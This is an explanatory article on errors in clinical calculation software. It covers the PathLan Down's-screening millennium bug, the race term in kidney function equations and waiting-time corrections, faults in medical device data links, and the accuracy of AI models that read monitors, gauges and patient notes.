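The hospital's program, PathLan, estimated the chance that a fetus had Down's syndrome. Such a calculation starts with the risk for the mother's age and adjusts it using her blood test results. Women whose risk is above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, can have amniocentesis, a more definitive test that carries a risk of miscarriage. PathLan got the mothers' ages wrong because of the millennium bug, a common fault in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year.

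In an invented example, a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 180 and her blood tests leave it unchanged, so she is above a cut-off of 1 in 250. If the program treats her as a much younger woman with a risk of 1 in 1,300, the same blood tests leave her far below the cut-off.

Chozos (2009), in *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery*, reconstructed the events from the official inquiry report. He counts 158 women who wrongly received a low-risk result. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news story about the same inquiry, gives 150 wrong results, four births and two late abortions.

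### Why the laboratory did not notice

In mid-January, about two weeks after the fault began, a maternity sister at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back and phoned the laboratory. She phoned again after receiving an implausibly low risk for an older woman. The laboratory worker who took the second call asked the colleague who had tested PathLan for the millennium bug on 4 January. Relying on that faulty test, he said there was no problem, so the worker didn't log the call.

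In April a senior member of the laboratory asked a colleague for an audit of the share of high-risk results. The colleague didn't consider it urgent, and the senior member went on leave. In May a midwife coordinator at a third hospital phoned three times to report that she was getting no high-risk results, then put her concerns in writing. When the audit was finally done, the head of department received the result as a note on his desk with "1.7%" written on it, and didn't realise what it was.

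The inquiry concluded that years of success had "led to a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software", according to The Independent. Staff attributed the odd results to a change in the mix of women being tested. Chozos adds that different people usually answered the phone. One worker heard the complaints from both hospitals but didn't connect them.

On 17 May the same worker found the decisive clue by accident. After correcting two women's birth dates, one of which was off by a couple of years, the worker saw that the calculated risks hadn't changed. Once the laboratory reached one of PathLan's original authors, he found and fixed the bug in 37 minutes.

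### Tests that catch such faults

The simplest test uses reference cases, which are invented patients with known answers. For QRISK2 the answers were easy to obtain, because the online calculator worked and, as *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* notes, the algorithm was available online. But typing the risk factors into SystmOne's form would have given the right score, so to find the fault a tester had to enter each relevant diagnosis code in an invented patient's record and let the calculator fill in the form from there. The statements by TPP and NHS England mention validation only of the repaired version. In Sheffield, a reference case of a 38-year-old with a known risk would probably have exposed the bug on 4 January. The reference answers need checking too, since coding errors have turned up in a benchmark that tests language models on clinical formulas.

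Thomas and Thimbleby criticise the published QRISK code for not checking its inputs. Such checks are useful but would probably have missed the SystmOne fault. A range check can reject a blood pressure of 1,200, but if a diagnosis is missing, the program receives a "no", which is a valid input.

Testers can also run the same patients' data through two independently written programs and investigate every disagreement. A second version of QRISK2 was available throughout, though the comparison works only if the second program doesn't rely on the same list of codes. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, in The Independent, reports that no other British hospital used PathLan for this purpose, so there was no obvious program to compare it with. The laboratory could still have asked another laboratory to calculate results for some of its cases.

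Boundary tests use values just below, at and just above a point where the program's behaviour should change. For PathLan the obvious boundary was the start of the year 2000, but the laboratory tested for the millennium bug only three days after that date, when the program was already producing wrong results. Cut-offs also need boundary tests. The NHS specification for this kind of program, *Software requirements for Down’s syndrome (T21), Edwards’ syndrome (T18) and Patau’s syndrome* (2020), gives an example with a cut-off of 1 in 150. A chance of 1 in 149.93 is rounded up to 1 in 150 and counts as higher chance, while 1 in 150.1 is rounded up to 1 in 151 and doesn't. Boundary tests would have done little to catch the SystmOne error, which depended on how someone had coded a diagnosis.

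Some faults get through all of these tests, so someone also has to monitor the scores after release. In Sheffield, monitoring would have exposed the fault quickly. If the audit's 1.7% held for all 4,000 women whom The Independent says had the test, about 68 got a high-risk result. PathLan missed another 150, so the total should have been about 218, or 5.5%, more than three times the reported rate. At 200 tests a week, the laboratory should have seen about 22 high-risk results in the first two weeks and would have seen about 7. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. The laboratory could have noticed this in January from its own data but didn't audit the rate until May.

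The NHS specification now requires such programs to be able to plot the monthly rate of positive results with 95% confidence intervals. Outside checks also help. A national quality service that reviewed laboratories every six months found that the Norfolk and Norwich hospital had entered wrong information into its Down's calculations, the Great Yarmouth Mercury reported. The hospital still had to recheck 2,247 tests.

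Monitoring the scores would have been less effective in SystmOne. Some of the errors dated from 2009, they partly cancelled out, and they changed most scores only slightly, so there may never have been a sudden shift to notice. It would have been better to compare the calculator's inputs with the patients' records. If 3% of a practice's patients have an irregular heartbeat on record but the calculator's inputs show it for only 2%, something is wrong with the codes, even if the average score looks normal.

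## The kidney formula that delayed transplants for Black patients

For years, software in American laboratories correctly calculated a published equation that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than anyone else with the same blood test, age and sex. Some of them joined the transplant queue late because of it. The equation itself was at fault, whereas QRISK2 was a sound formula that SystmOne supplied with wrong inputs. Checking the software against reference cases or a second program would not have exposed the flaw in the kidney equation, since every correct program gave the same answer. The measurement wasn't at fault, unlike pulse oximeter readings on darker skin.

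### Why laboratories estimate filtration

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and track how fast it leaves the blood or appears in the urine. This is too slow for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate (eGFR) from creatinine. Northwestern University explains that this waste product comes from both food and the everyday breakdown of muscle.

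Creatinine builds up in the blood until the kidneys remove as much as the body produces. Roughly, then:

filtration = creatinine produced per minute ÷ creatinine concentration in the blood

The laboratory measures the concentration of creatinine in the blood but not how much the body produces. A muscular young man produces more creatinine than a frail old woman, so the equations use age and sex as stand-ins for production, and they came to use race as well.

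The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026) dates the adjustment to 1999 and attributes it partly to studies with few Black patients. Those studies found higher creatinine in Black participants, which researchers explained by greater muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls that explanation a misconception and a stereotype. The equation used then, MDRD, came to multiply a Black patient's result by 1.212.

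In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a replacement formula. The group pooled data from ten studies covering 8,254 people whose filtration had been measured, nearly a third of them Black, and fitted a regression. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how this analysis produced the race factor of 1.159. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured filtration about 16% higher on average, but the regression did not identify the cause of the difference.

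### One blood test and three results

Here Scr is the creatinine concentration in mg/dL, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

with α at −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. In 2021 the same group refitted the equation to the same data without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

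with α at −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL, the 2009 formula without the race term gives 141 × (3.7/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 141 × 0.1810 × 0.7038 = 18.0. The "min" factor equals 1 because 3.7 is above 0.9. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a kidney with a result of 20 or below.

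| Equation | His eGFR | Can waiting time start? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, without the race term | 18.0 | yes |
| 2009, with the race term | 20.8 | no |
| 2021 | 19.1 | yes |

The race term alone kept him from accruing waiting time. It did the same to every Black patient whose result from the 2009 formula would have been between 17.3 and 20 without it. A patient whose result falls by 2 units a year takes about 16 months to cross that range, and waiting time largely determines a patient's place in the queue.

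A 50-year-old man reached an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.4 mg/dL if the form listed him as white and about 3.8 if it listed him as Black. The formula had no intermediate value for a man with one Black parent.

These equations slightly enlarge errors in the blood test because the exponent is close to −1.2. If the analyser reads 5% too high, the eGFR comes out 5.7% too low (1.05^−1.2 = 0.943), and if it reads 5% too low, the eGFR comes out 6.3% too high. The second error would raise the man's 2021 result from 19.1 to 20.3 and stop his waiting-time clock again. But a laboratory error like that affects patients of every race and may be gone at the next test, whereas the race term added 15.9% to Black patients' results on every test.

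### The case for and against removing race

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. Its final report, announced in the foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021), recommended the 2021 creatinine equation and wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C.

The CKD-EPI group had tested the candidate formulas on 4,050 people whose kidney filtration had been measured, 579 of them Black. In the table, a plus sign means the typical estimate was too high.

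| Equation | Bias, Black | Bias, others | Within 30% of measured, Black | Within 30%, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85% | 90% |
| 2009, race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86% | 90% |
| 2021, creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87% | 87% |
| Cystatin C alone | +0.1 | −0.7 | 85% | 89% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 91% | 91% |

Supporters of the race term can cite the first and third rows. For Black patients, the 2021 creatinine equation is off by about as much as the old one, but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, it is off by more than the old one. The gap in bias between the groups grew from 3.2 units to 7.6.

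An estimate that is too low can also harm patients, because doctors may withhold a drug, reduce its dose, or diagnose kidney disease in someone who doesn't have it. The new equation can miss early disease in patients who are not Black. When applied to a sample of US adults, it raised the estimated number of Black people with chronic kidney disease by about 0.6 million and lowered the estimate for everyone else by about 3.1 million.

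One argument for removing the race multiplier is that overestimating kidney function does more harm than underestimating it. An estimate that is too high delays diagnosis, referral to a specialist and placement on the transplant list, and Black Americans already have more than three times white Americans' rate of kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The other argument is that race is a poor proxy for how much creatinine any one person produces. If a Black man produces no more creatinine than a white man of his age, the multiplier makes his estimate too high, even if it fits the average. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that the task force weighed such consequences alongside accuracy.

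The accuracy figures are of limited use for transplant decisions. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured filtration below 30, and the average for all 579 was 84. The biases in the table therefore come mostly from people with far healthier kidneys, and 14 people are too few to show which equation is more accurate at a filtration near 20. The scatter in individual estimates is also larger than the race term. If a patient's true filtration is 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as "within 30%", and about one estimate in eight falls outside that range.

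Levels of cystatin C, a protein, depend much less on muscle than creatinine levels do. Combining the two measures brought the bias for Black participants almost to zero without using race, and gave the best accuracy in both groups. Cost is one obstacle. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that 20% to 30% of patients at Cook County Health in Chicago pay for their own care, which the clinicians had to weigh before adding the test. However, Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function affect kidney* (2022) describes a study in which the new creatinine equation seemed to give more similar potential waiting times for transplants than the cystatin C equation did, though the researchers wanted the finding checked in larger groups.

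Pharmacists have been slower to switch. Pharmacy leaders at MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, at first objected to the new equation because of drug dosing, according to McGovern. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too.

### Giving the waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based eGFR on 27 July 2022. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that programs could use any formula without a race variable. The choice of formula can matter. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the 2009 equation without its race term gives an eGFR of 19.2, and the 2021 equation gives 20.4.

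*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did not help people already on the list. The network's board therefore voted unanimously to backdate their waiting times, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Every kidney program had a year to notify its candidates, search its whole list and submit the corrections. For each patient, it needed proof that an eGFR above 20 with the race term would have been 20 or less without it (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023). Good Morning America reports that the start of one patient's waiting time, Evans's, was moved from April 2019 to 2015.

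By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The mean was about 2.4 years, so some patients had lost far more than the median.

Of those credited, 7,484 received a kidney during the study period, but many would have eventually received one anyway. The change in the transplant rate is therefore better evidence of the policy's effect. When the policy began, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among all others. The policy was not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. But HCPLive reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, which is consistent with the policy having caused the rise, because living donors usually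 give to a chosen person regardless of waiting time.

After the jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy had made up for a past injustice, and that getting patients onto the list at all remains the challenge. His account may explain why there was no second jump, but it doesn't explain the decline, because the rate fell equally fast among other candidates.

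Moving some people up a queue moves others down, so "no significant change" for other candidates doesn't mean that none of them waited longer. They outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, and the overall transplant rate rose during the study, so any loss per person was probably too small to detect.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates got credit, which surprised Khazanchi. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so there was no earlier test to correct. Others probably had an earlier test that nobody could find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction and 109 received one. For 104 of the others, the required laboratory documents were not available. The tests could be years old and in another health system's files. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Khazanchi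 suggested that some centres had more resources than others to search for them.

In February 2026 a federal judge was considering class-action status for a lawsuit over the formula against the hospital Cedars-Sinai and UNOS, the nonprofit that has long run the transplant network, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

### What the software should have stored

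Suppose a program finds an old report with the words "eGFR 24, Black" and nothing else. If the laboratory used MDRD, removing the race term gives 24 ÷ 1.212 = 19.8, and the patient gets years of credit. If it used the 2009 equation, the result is 24 ÷ 1.159 = 20.7, and the report doesn't qualify. Nobody can tell which result is right without the creatinine value or the name of the equation.

A complete entry for the 50-year-old man might look like this:

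| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement | creatinine 3.7 mg/dL, 14 March 2019 |
| Other inputs used | age 50, male, race entered as Black |
| Formula | CKD-EPI creatinine, 2009 version |
| Result | 20.8 |
| Validated on | 3,896 people in 16 studies, 10% of them Black |
| In use at this laboratory | June 2011 to March 2022, then CKD-EPI 2021 |

With entries like this, a hospital could have found its affected patients with one search and recalculated every result in seconds. Each entry has to show the race the software used at the time, because a patient's registration today doesn't show which box a laboratory clerk ticked in 2019. Only candidates registered as Black can get credit, and *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes rules requiring transplant programs to document how they confirm each candidate's race. Some commenters worried that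 people of mixed descent would be left out.

The validation field matters for patients of every race. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites early data in which the 2009 equation, which had no term for Indians, significantly overestimated their GFR. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the groups used to develop these equations included few people with cancer. Software that stores this information can at least warn a doctor when a patient is outside the tested population.

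It is harder to say when the formula was replaced, because old versions stay in use. Some bedside analysers can't easily be updated, and the clinicians on McGovern's panel advised sending a sample to the main laboratory at least once a year. Language models can also reproduce an outdated equation from their training data. The 2009 version is still current in Europe, where the federation of clinical laboratories supports it without the values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. It is the more accurate of the two for people who are not Black.

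A growing number of medical specialties are moving away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The transplant network's score for donated kidneys used to rate a kidney from a Black donor as up to 20 percentage points worse. The network has refitted the score and has used the new version since 31 October 2024 (OPTN, 2025).

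Each change of equation leaves a step in patients' eGFR charts. With an unchanged creatinine of 3.7, the man's eGFR would drop from 20.8 to 19.1 when his laboratory switched, and a white man's would rise from 18.0 to 19.1. One of McGovern's panellists said that patients who follow their own results find even small shifts worrying. Software that has kept the creatinine values can remove the step by recalculating the whole chart with one equation.

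## AI models that read dials and monitor screens

Software can recalculate an old kidney result only if the creatinine value was recorded correctly. In a well-equipped hospital, the analyser or bedside monitor sends its readings over a network, so no AI has to read a screen. Where that link is missing, someone copies the number by hand, or an AI model reads it from a camera image.

### Direct links and their faults

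A direct link to the monitor is usually the best option. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) compared manual and automatic recording across 200 vital sign measurements. Automatic recording cut the delay in entering readings into the record from 7.7 minutes to 0.6 and raised completeness from 95% to 98%.

Records that depend on people can be far off. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared vital signs charted by nurses with readings stored directly from the monitors in a children's intensive care unit in Indiana. Oxygen saturation typically differed by 2 points, but the largest gap in heart rate was 87 beats per minute. For continuous drug infusions, the record matched the bedside pump only about 31% of the time. Timing probably explains some of that mismatch,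 because the researchers accepted record entries up to 24 hours away from the bedside check.

Links can also introduce errors, such as filing a reading under the wrong patient. ANSM (2026), the French medicines regulator, published a notice that Sentinel, a Spacelabs program that stores ECGs, can assign an ECG report to the wrong person if a user opens a second test without properly closing the first and then clicks "Cancel" on the warning. Other readings arrive without a valid patient number. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* reports that, in a sample of infusion pump records from a newborn intensive care unit, 76% had a valid patient number and only 68% had valid entries for both patient and drug.

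The unit of a reading can also be wrong. An FDA recall record describes Roche glucose meters that may display mmol/L instead of mg/dL. A reading of 180 mg/dL would then appear as 10, and someone who took that for mg/dL would think the patient's glucose was lethally low and might give sugar repeatedly. This fault is in the meter's display, but a data link that sends the number without its unit creates the same risk.

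A survey of more than 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals, described in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, found that inaccurate clocks were widespread. An hour-old glucose reading can therefore look current.

The worst reported harm came from data that never reached the people who needed to review it. Between July 2022 and July 2024, a Philips service for outpatients who wear a heart monitor failed to send some ECG events, including episodes of ventricular tachycardia, to the technicians who review them. The FDA recall record gives the cause as a disabled analysis step in the software. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. Vital Sync, a remote monitoring system with 78 installations, had a similar fault. It did not receive one bedside monitor's alarms for a missing pulse or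 missing breaths, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HealthCast "Vital Sync" Remote Patient Monitoring System* (2026). When such an alarm is lost, the remote screen looks the same as it does for a patient who is doing well.

A data link can also change the value. Consumer Recalls USA's *Nova Biomedical Corporation recalls StatStrip Glucose Ketone (mmol/L) Hospital Meter System* reproduces an FDA recall of a meter that could send wrong results over WiFi if the user opened the results screen during the transfer. Hazara and colleagues used uploads from StatStrip meters as the reference when they counted copying errors in Melbourne. Nothing suggests that the bug affected their study, but automatic uploads need an occasional check against the meter's display.

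### Screen readers built for one task

A camera makes sense when an instrument has no usable data connection. *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors* (Chau, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes hospitals in poorer countries that rely on a mix of old and donated monitors, many of which can't export data. Home blood pressure monitors with Bluetooth cost more than those without it and can be hard to set up. Some instruments, such as pressure dials and liquid thermometers, have a scale but no electronics.

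Chau and colleagues built a system in Vietnam that uses a chain of narrow trained models to read a phone photo of a bedside monitor. The first model finds the screen, and the software straightens the image as if the photo had been taken from directly in front. A second model locates each of eight vital signs, and a third recognises the characters. Fixed rules then correct likely confusions, such as an S for a 5, and discard impossible values, such as an oxygen saturation above 100% or a heart rate above 300.

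The researchers used 6,498 images. About 4,400 came from public collections. The other 2,098, which they kept for testing, were phone photos from a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. On those photos, the system read 11,892 of 12,002 values correctly (99.1%). Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.6% for heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, and about 98% for pulse rate and temperature.

NEWS2 needs five numbers from such a screen. The error rates for reading them add up to 5.6%, so at most about one score in 18 would include a misread value, and many of those misreadings wouldn't change the points. That looks better than the 13% of glucose values that the Melbourne nurses copied wrongly, although the tasks were different.

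The rules that reject impossible values can't catch a plausible mistake. If the system reads a saturation of 88% as 98%, a patient who should get 3 points for oxygen gets none. The system also labelled 0.68% of pulse rates as heart rates. Heart rate comes from the ECG and pulse rate from the oximeter. The two usually agree, but they can differ when an irregular rhythm includes heartbeats too weak to produce a pulse.

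Screens can also change in ways the developers didn't expect. *Streamlining data recording through optical character recognition* (Nitayavardhana, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a phone-based reader in intensive care units in Hong Kong, Thailand and Australia. The reader captured 96.9% of 1,018 values correctly and cut the time for entering a patient's data from 6.0 minutes to 3.4. But on one type of monitor in Hong Kong, it got only 31 of 40 values right, with eight wrong and one missing. The researchers suspect the screen was showing a second arterial pressure trace. Eight photos of one monitor are too few for a reliable accuracy figure, but a check for blur or glare wouldn't catch this kind of error, because the photo can be clear.

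That system fills in research records, so its errors don't directly change treatment. Chau and colleagues cite another project that connected a screen reader to a drug infusion controller, forming a closed loop. The screen reader's reported accuracy of 99.87% was measured on synthetic images. Even at that accuracy, a system that took one reading a minute would make about two errors a day.

Strom, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Optical Character Recognition of Home Blood Pressure Measurements, a Randomized Trial*, built a model that reads photos of blood pressure monitors and can reject a photo. They trained it on 4,000 pictures taken with deliberately varied lighting, angle and focus. They then asked fifty patients in Iowa to measure their blood pressure twice a day for two weeks. The patients sent photos of the display in one week and texted the numbers in the other, with the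 order of the two methods randomized.

The patients sent 510 photos. Six files would not open, and the reader rejected 17.9% of the photos, mostly for blur, glare or shadows. It read 98.3% of the rest correctly, with seven errors, so about four photos in five produced a correct reading. A rejection does little harm here, since a patient at home can usually take another picture. Photos also make it harder for patients to report a wrong number. Strom and colleagues cite research in which half of patients reported values that differed from those stored in their monitors.

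The researchers expect newer general-purpose models to reject far fewer photos. GPT-4 Turbo could read all but one of the rejected examples they published. Rejecting fewer photos is an advantage only if the model doesn't guess at unreadable ones.

### General models and the problem of the pointer

General-purpose vision-language models need no special training for each device and can try to read both dials and screens. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (October 2025) introduced MeasureBench, a test with 1,272 real photos of 26 types of instrument and 1,170 artificial images. For each real photo, annotators set a range of acceptable readings, such as 62 to 66 psi. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the range and had the right unit.

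The best of 18 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 30.2% of the real photos. Its results depended heavily on the type of display:

| Type of display | Correct readings, real photos |
| --- | --- |
| Digital | 80.2% |
| Dial | 31.5% |
| Straight scale, such as a ruler | 21.9% |
| Several designs combined, such as some water meters | 3.8% |

Reading a digital display is mostly character recognition. To read a dial, a model has to find the tip of the pointer, identify the numbers on either side, work out the value of each small division and estimate where the pointer lies between those numbers. The models usually described this procedure correctly and then got a detail wrong. On an ammeter, for example, misreading by one small mark turns 4.5 amperes into 4.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right unit 96% of the time, so it generally recognised what the instrument was measuring.

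Part of the reason may be how these models process images. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) explains that a typical model divides a picture into fixed patches and learns to match pictures with their descriptions. The description "a pressure gauge" fits equally well whether the needle points to 60 or 64, so this training teaches the model little about the needle's exact angle.

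When the visual evidence is weak, a model may default to a common answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the models tested on MeasureBench, gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the real clock photos. Detailed instructions on how to read each instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points, and longer reasoning barely helped the models tested with it. Two older, specialized gauge readers did even worse. They worked on their own test images but got at most 12% of the values right on MeasureBench's real dials.

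Six months later, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported a much better result for a Google DeepMind model for robots that inspect industrial sites. On the company's own instrument-reading test, the model scored 93%, compared with 23% for its predecessor. It zooms in on the gauge, marks points on it and runs a short program to work out the proportions. For example, if a needle has moved through 150 degrees of a 270-degree scale from 0 to 100 psi, the reading is 150 ÷ 270 × 100, or about 56 psi. The model still scored 86% without the zoom and the code, so most of the improvement came from the model itself.

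*InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported a far lower figure. The researchers tested 24 models on 2,922 real industrial scenes containing instruments such as oil-level gauges and pressure dials. The best model gave the right value and unit in 25.7% of cases, even in the best of five runs. For oil-level gauges, many answers were stray letters or words such as "STOP" instead of a reading. Camera angle alone accounted for 21% of the errors in values, partly hidden instruments for 18%, and a mixture of causes for 37%.

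### Why the scores range from 26% to 93%

The tests used different kinds of pictures. MeasureBench excludes blurry and obstructed photos, while Shen and colleagues deliberately kept oil stains, haze and awkward angles. Graesser and Xu don't state how many images they used or how close an answer had to be. The tolerance matters a great deal because a gauge reading that is off by 3 units passes if the tolerance is 5 but fails if it is 2. A company that designs its own test may also have trained its model on similar images.

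Better models probably explain much of the rise between October 2025 and April 2026, since the older Gemini robotics model scored only 23% on the same test as its successor. The low score from September 2026 is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, as examples of recent models, so they may not have tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. Testing those models on the same scenes, with the ability to zoom in and run code, would show how much of the difficulty remains.

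The evidence for newer models is indirect. *PointerBench* (October 2026) tests how precisely models can locate small targets on a computer screen. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 83.2% of the time, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%. The best score was 98.8% on the spreadsheet part of the test and 69.6% on the text part. Two other models scored about 3%, mainly because they gave positions in the wrong coordinate system, which is like using the wrong unit. These results suggest that the best models can now locate small details fairly well, but a computer screen lacks the glare and tilt of a photographed dial.

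Moving pointers are even harder to read. In *Lost in Motion* (April 2026), every model failed with moving gauges in every setting, except that GPT-5.4 passed with a linear depth gauge as it opened and closed. The pass criteria reflected industrial needs and may be stricter than medicine requires. But the skill is relevant to manual blood pressure measurement, in which a clinician reads a falling needle or mercury column.

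Few of these tests used medical instruments:

| Study | What the system read | Medical instruments? | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chau and colleagues | bedside monitors | yes | 99.1% |
| Nitayavardhana and colleagues | intensive care screens | yes | 96.9% |
| Strom and colleagues | home blood pressure monitors | yes | 98.3% of accepted photos |
| *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* | 26 types of instrument | a few | 30.2% |
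| Graesser and Xu | industrial gauges | no | 93% |
| *Lost in Motion* | moving gauges | no | one model passed, with one gauge |
| Shen and colleagues | industrial scenes | no | 25.7% |

All three medical studies tested narrow systems that mostly read digits. MeasureBench includes pulse oximeters and blood pressure gauges, but it mixes them with water meters and speedometers, so its overall score can't be applied to any one type of instrument. A hospital that wants a general model to read a medical dial would need to run its own test.

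### The same model in a different interface

A July 2026 study by Wasif and colleagues tested AI models on eye charts, which are a medical test but not a measuring instrument. On a tumbling-E chart, designed for people who can't read Roman letters, every symbol is an E facing left, right, up or down. Naming the direction is a bit like reading a needle, because only the orientation matters. The researchers gave seven charts, including one of ordinary letters as a control, to four commercial models through their chat apps. In the apps' fast mode, accuracy ranged from 43% for Gemini to 97% for GPT.

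Claude's accuracy depended on how it received the images. With detailed instructions, it scored 98.6% when a program sent the images directly, but 72% to 74% in the chat app. Nearly all of the gap came from the chart on which every E faced up, which Claude read perfectly through the direct connection but got almost entirely wrong in the app's fast mode.

But when the researchers left out the rule for working out the direction, the direct connection's score fell to 50%, while the chat app's rose to 80% or a little more. So a test result applies only to the combination of model, interface and instructions that was tested. The researchers also didn't record the exact model version in every session, so an update could explain part of the difference.

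### How to catch a misreading

A wrong reading does no harm if the system rejects it. To test whether models would reject images they couldn't read, Shen and colleagues included some in which the needle was hidden or the scale was illegible. The models should have abstained, but they often gave a value anyway. They were also tested on whether their confidence matched their accuracy, using the F1 score, which falls when confident readings are wrong or correct readings come with low confidence. The best model scored 51.8%.

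Asking the same model again is a weak check because its answers can be consistent but wrong, like those of the biased HbA1c analysers. On eye charts where every E faced the same way, Gemini's fast mode reported the same direction for all the symbols in 96% of trials, but its overall accuracy was only 43%.

Comparing different models worked better. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority answer correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.998). But each model's own answers counted towards the majority, and models that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer. Requiring unanimity would also leave a person to check 68% of the symbols in fast mode, because all four models agreed on only 32%.

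Bedside monitors are easier to check because some of their numbers depend on one another. Mean arterial pressure is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic. For a patient at 120/80, it is about 93. If the software misreads the 120 as 170, the formula gives 110, which doesn't match the 93 on the screen and so reveals the mistake. The Vietnamese system already reads all three numbers, so it could run this check on every photo, although it would still miss errors of a few points. A dial usually has no second number to compare, so the software could show a nurse the photo next to its reading and ask them to confirm the value before using it in a formula.

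## Language models that apply clinical formulas to patient notes

Language models can try to find the readings in a patient's notes and apply a clinical formula to them. A doctor pastes in a few paragraphs about a patient and asks for a risk score or a dose, and the model replies with a number that depends on several separate steps.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, work through the case of an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall, weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Doctors need to know how fast his kidneys clear creatinine, because the doses of many drugs depend on it. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates the rate in mL per minute:

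clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) [× 0.85 if female]

(140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25.2

| Step | For this patient | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the formula | Cockcroft–Gault | picking a different kidney equation |
| Recalling it | no sex factor, since he is a man | leaving out the 0.85 for a woman |
| Extracting the inputs | creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | using yesterday's value, or one in µmol/L |
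| Arithmetic | 25.2 | a slip in the multiplication |
| Turning the result into advice | the dose for a clearance of 25 | the dose for healthier kidneys |

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these errors. A model can also use the wrong weight. Some versions of the formula use a patient's ideal weight, which is 59.6 kg for a man of this height and gives a result of 31.3. Many drug labels change the dose at 30, so the choice of weight could determine his dose.

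### A benchmark of 55 calculators

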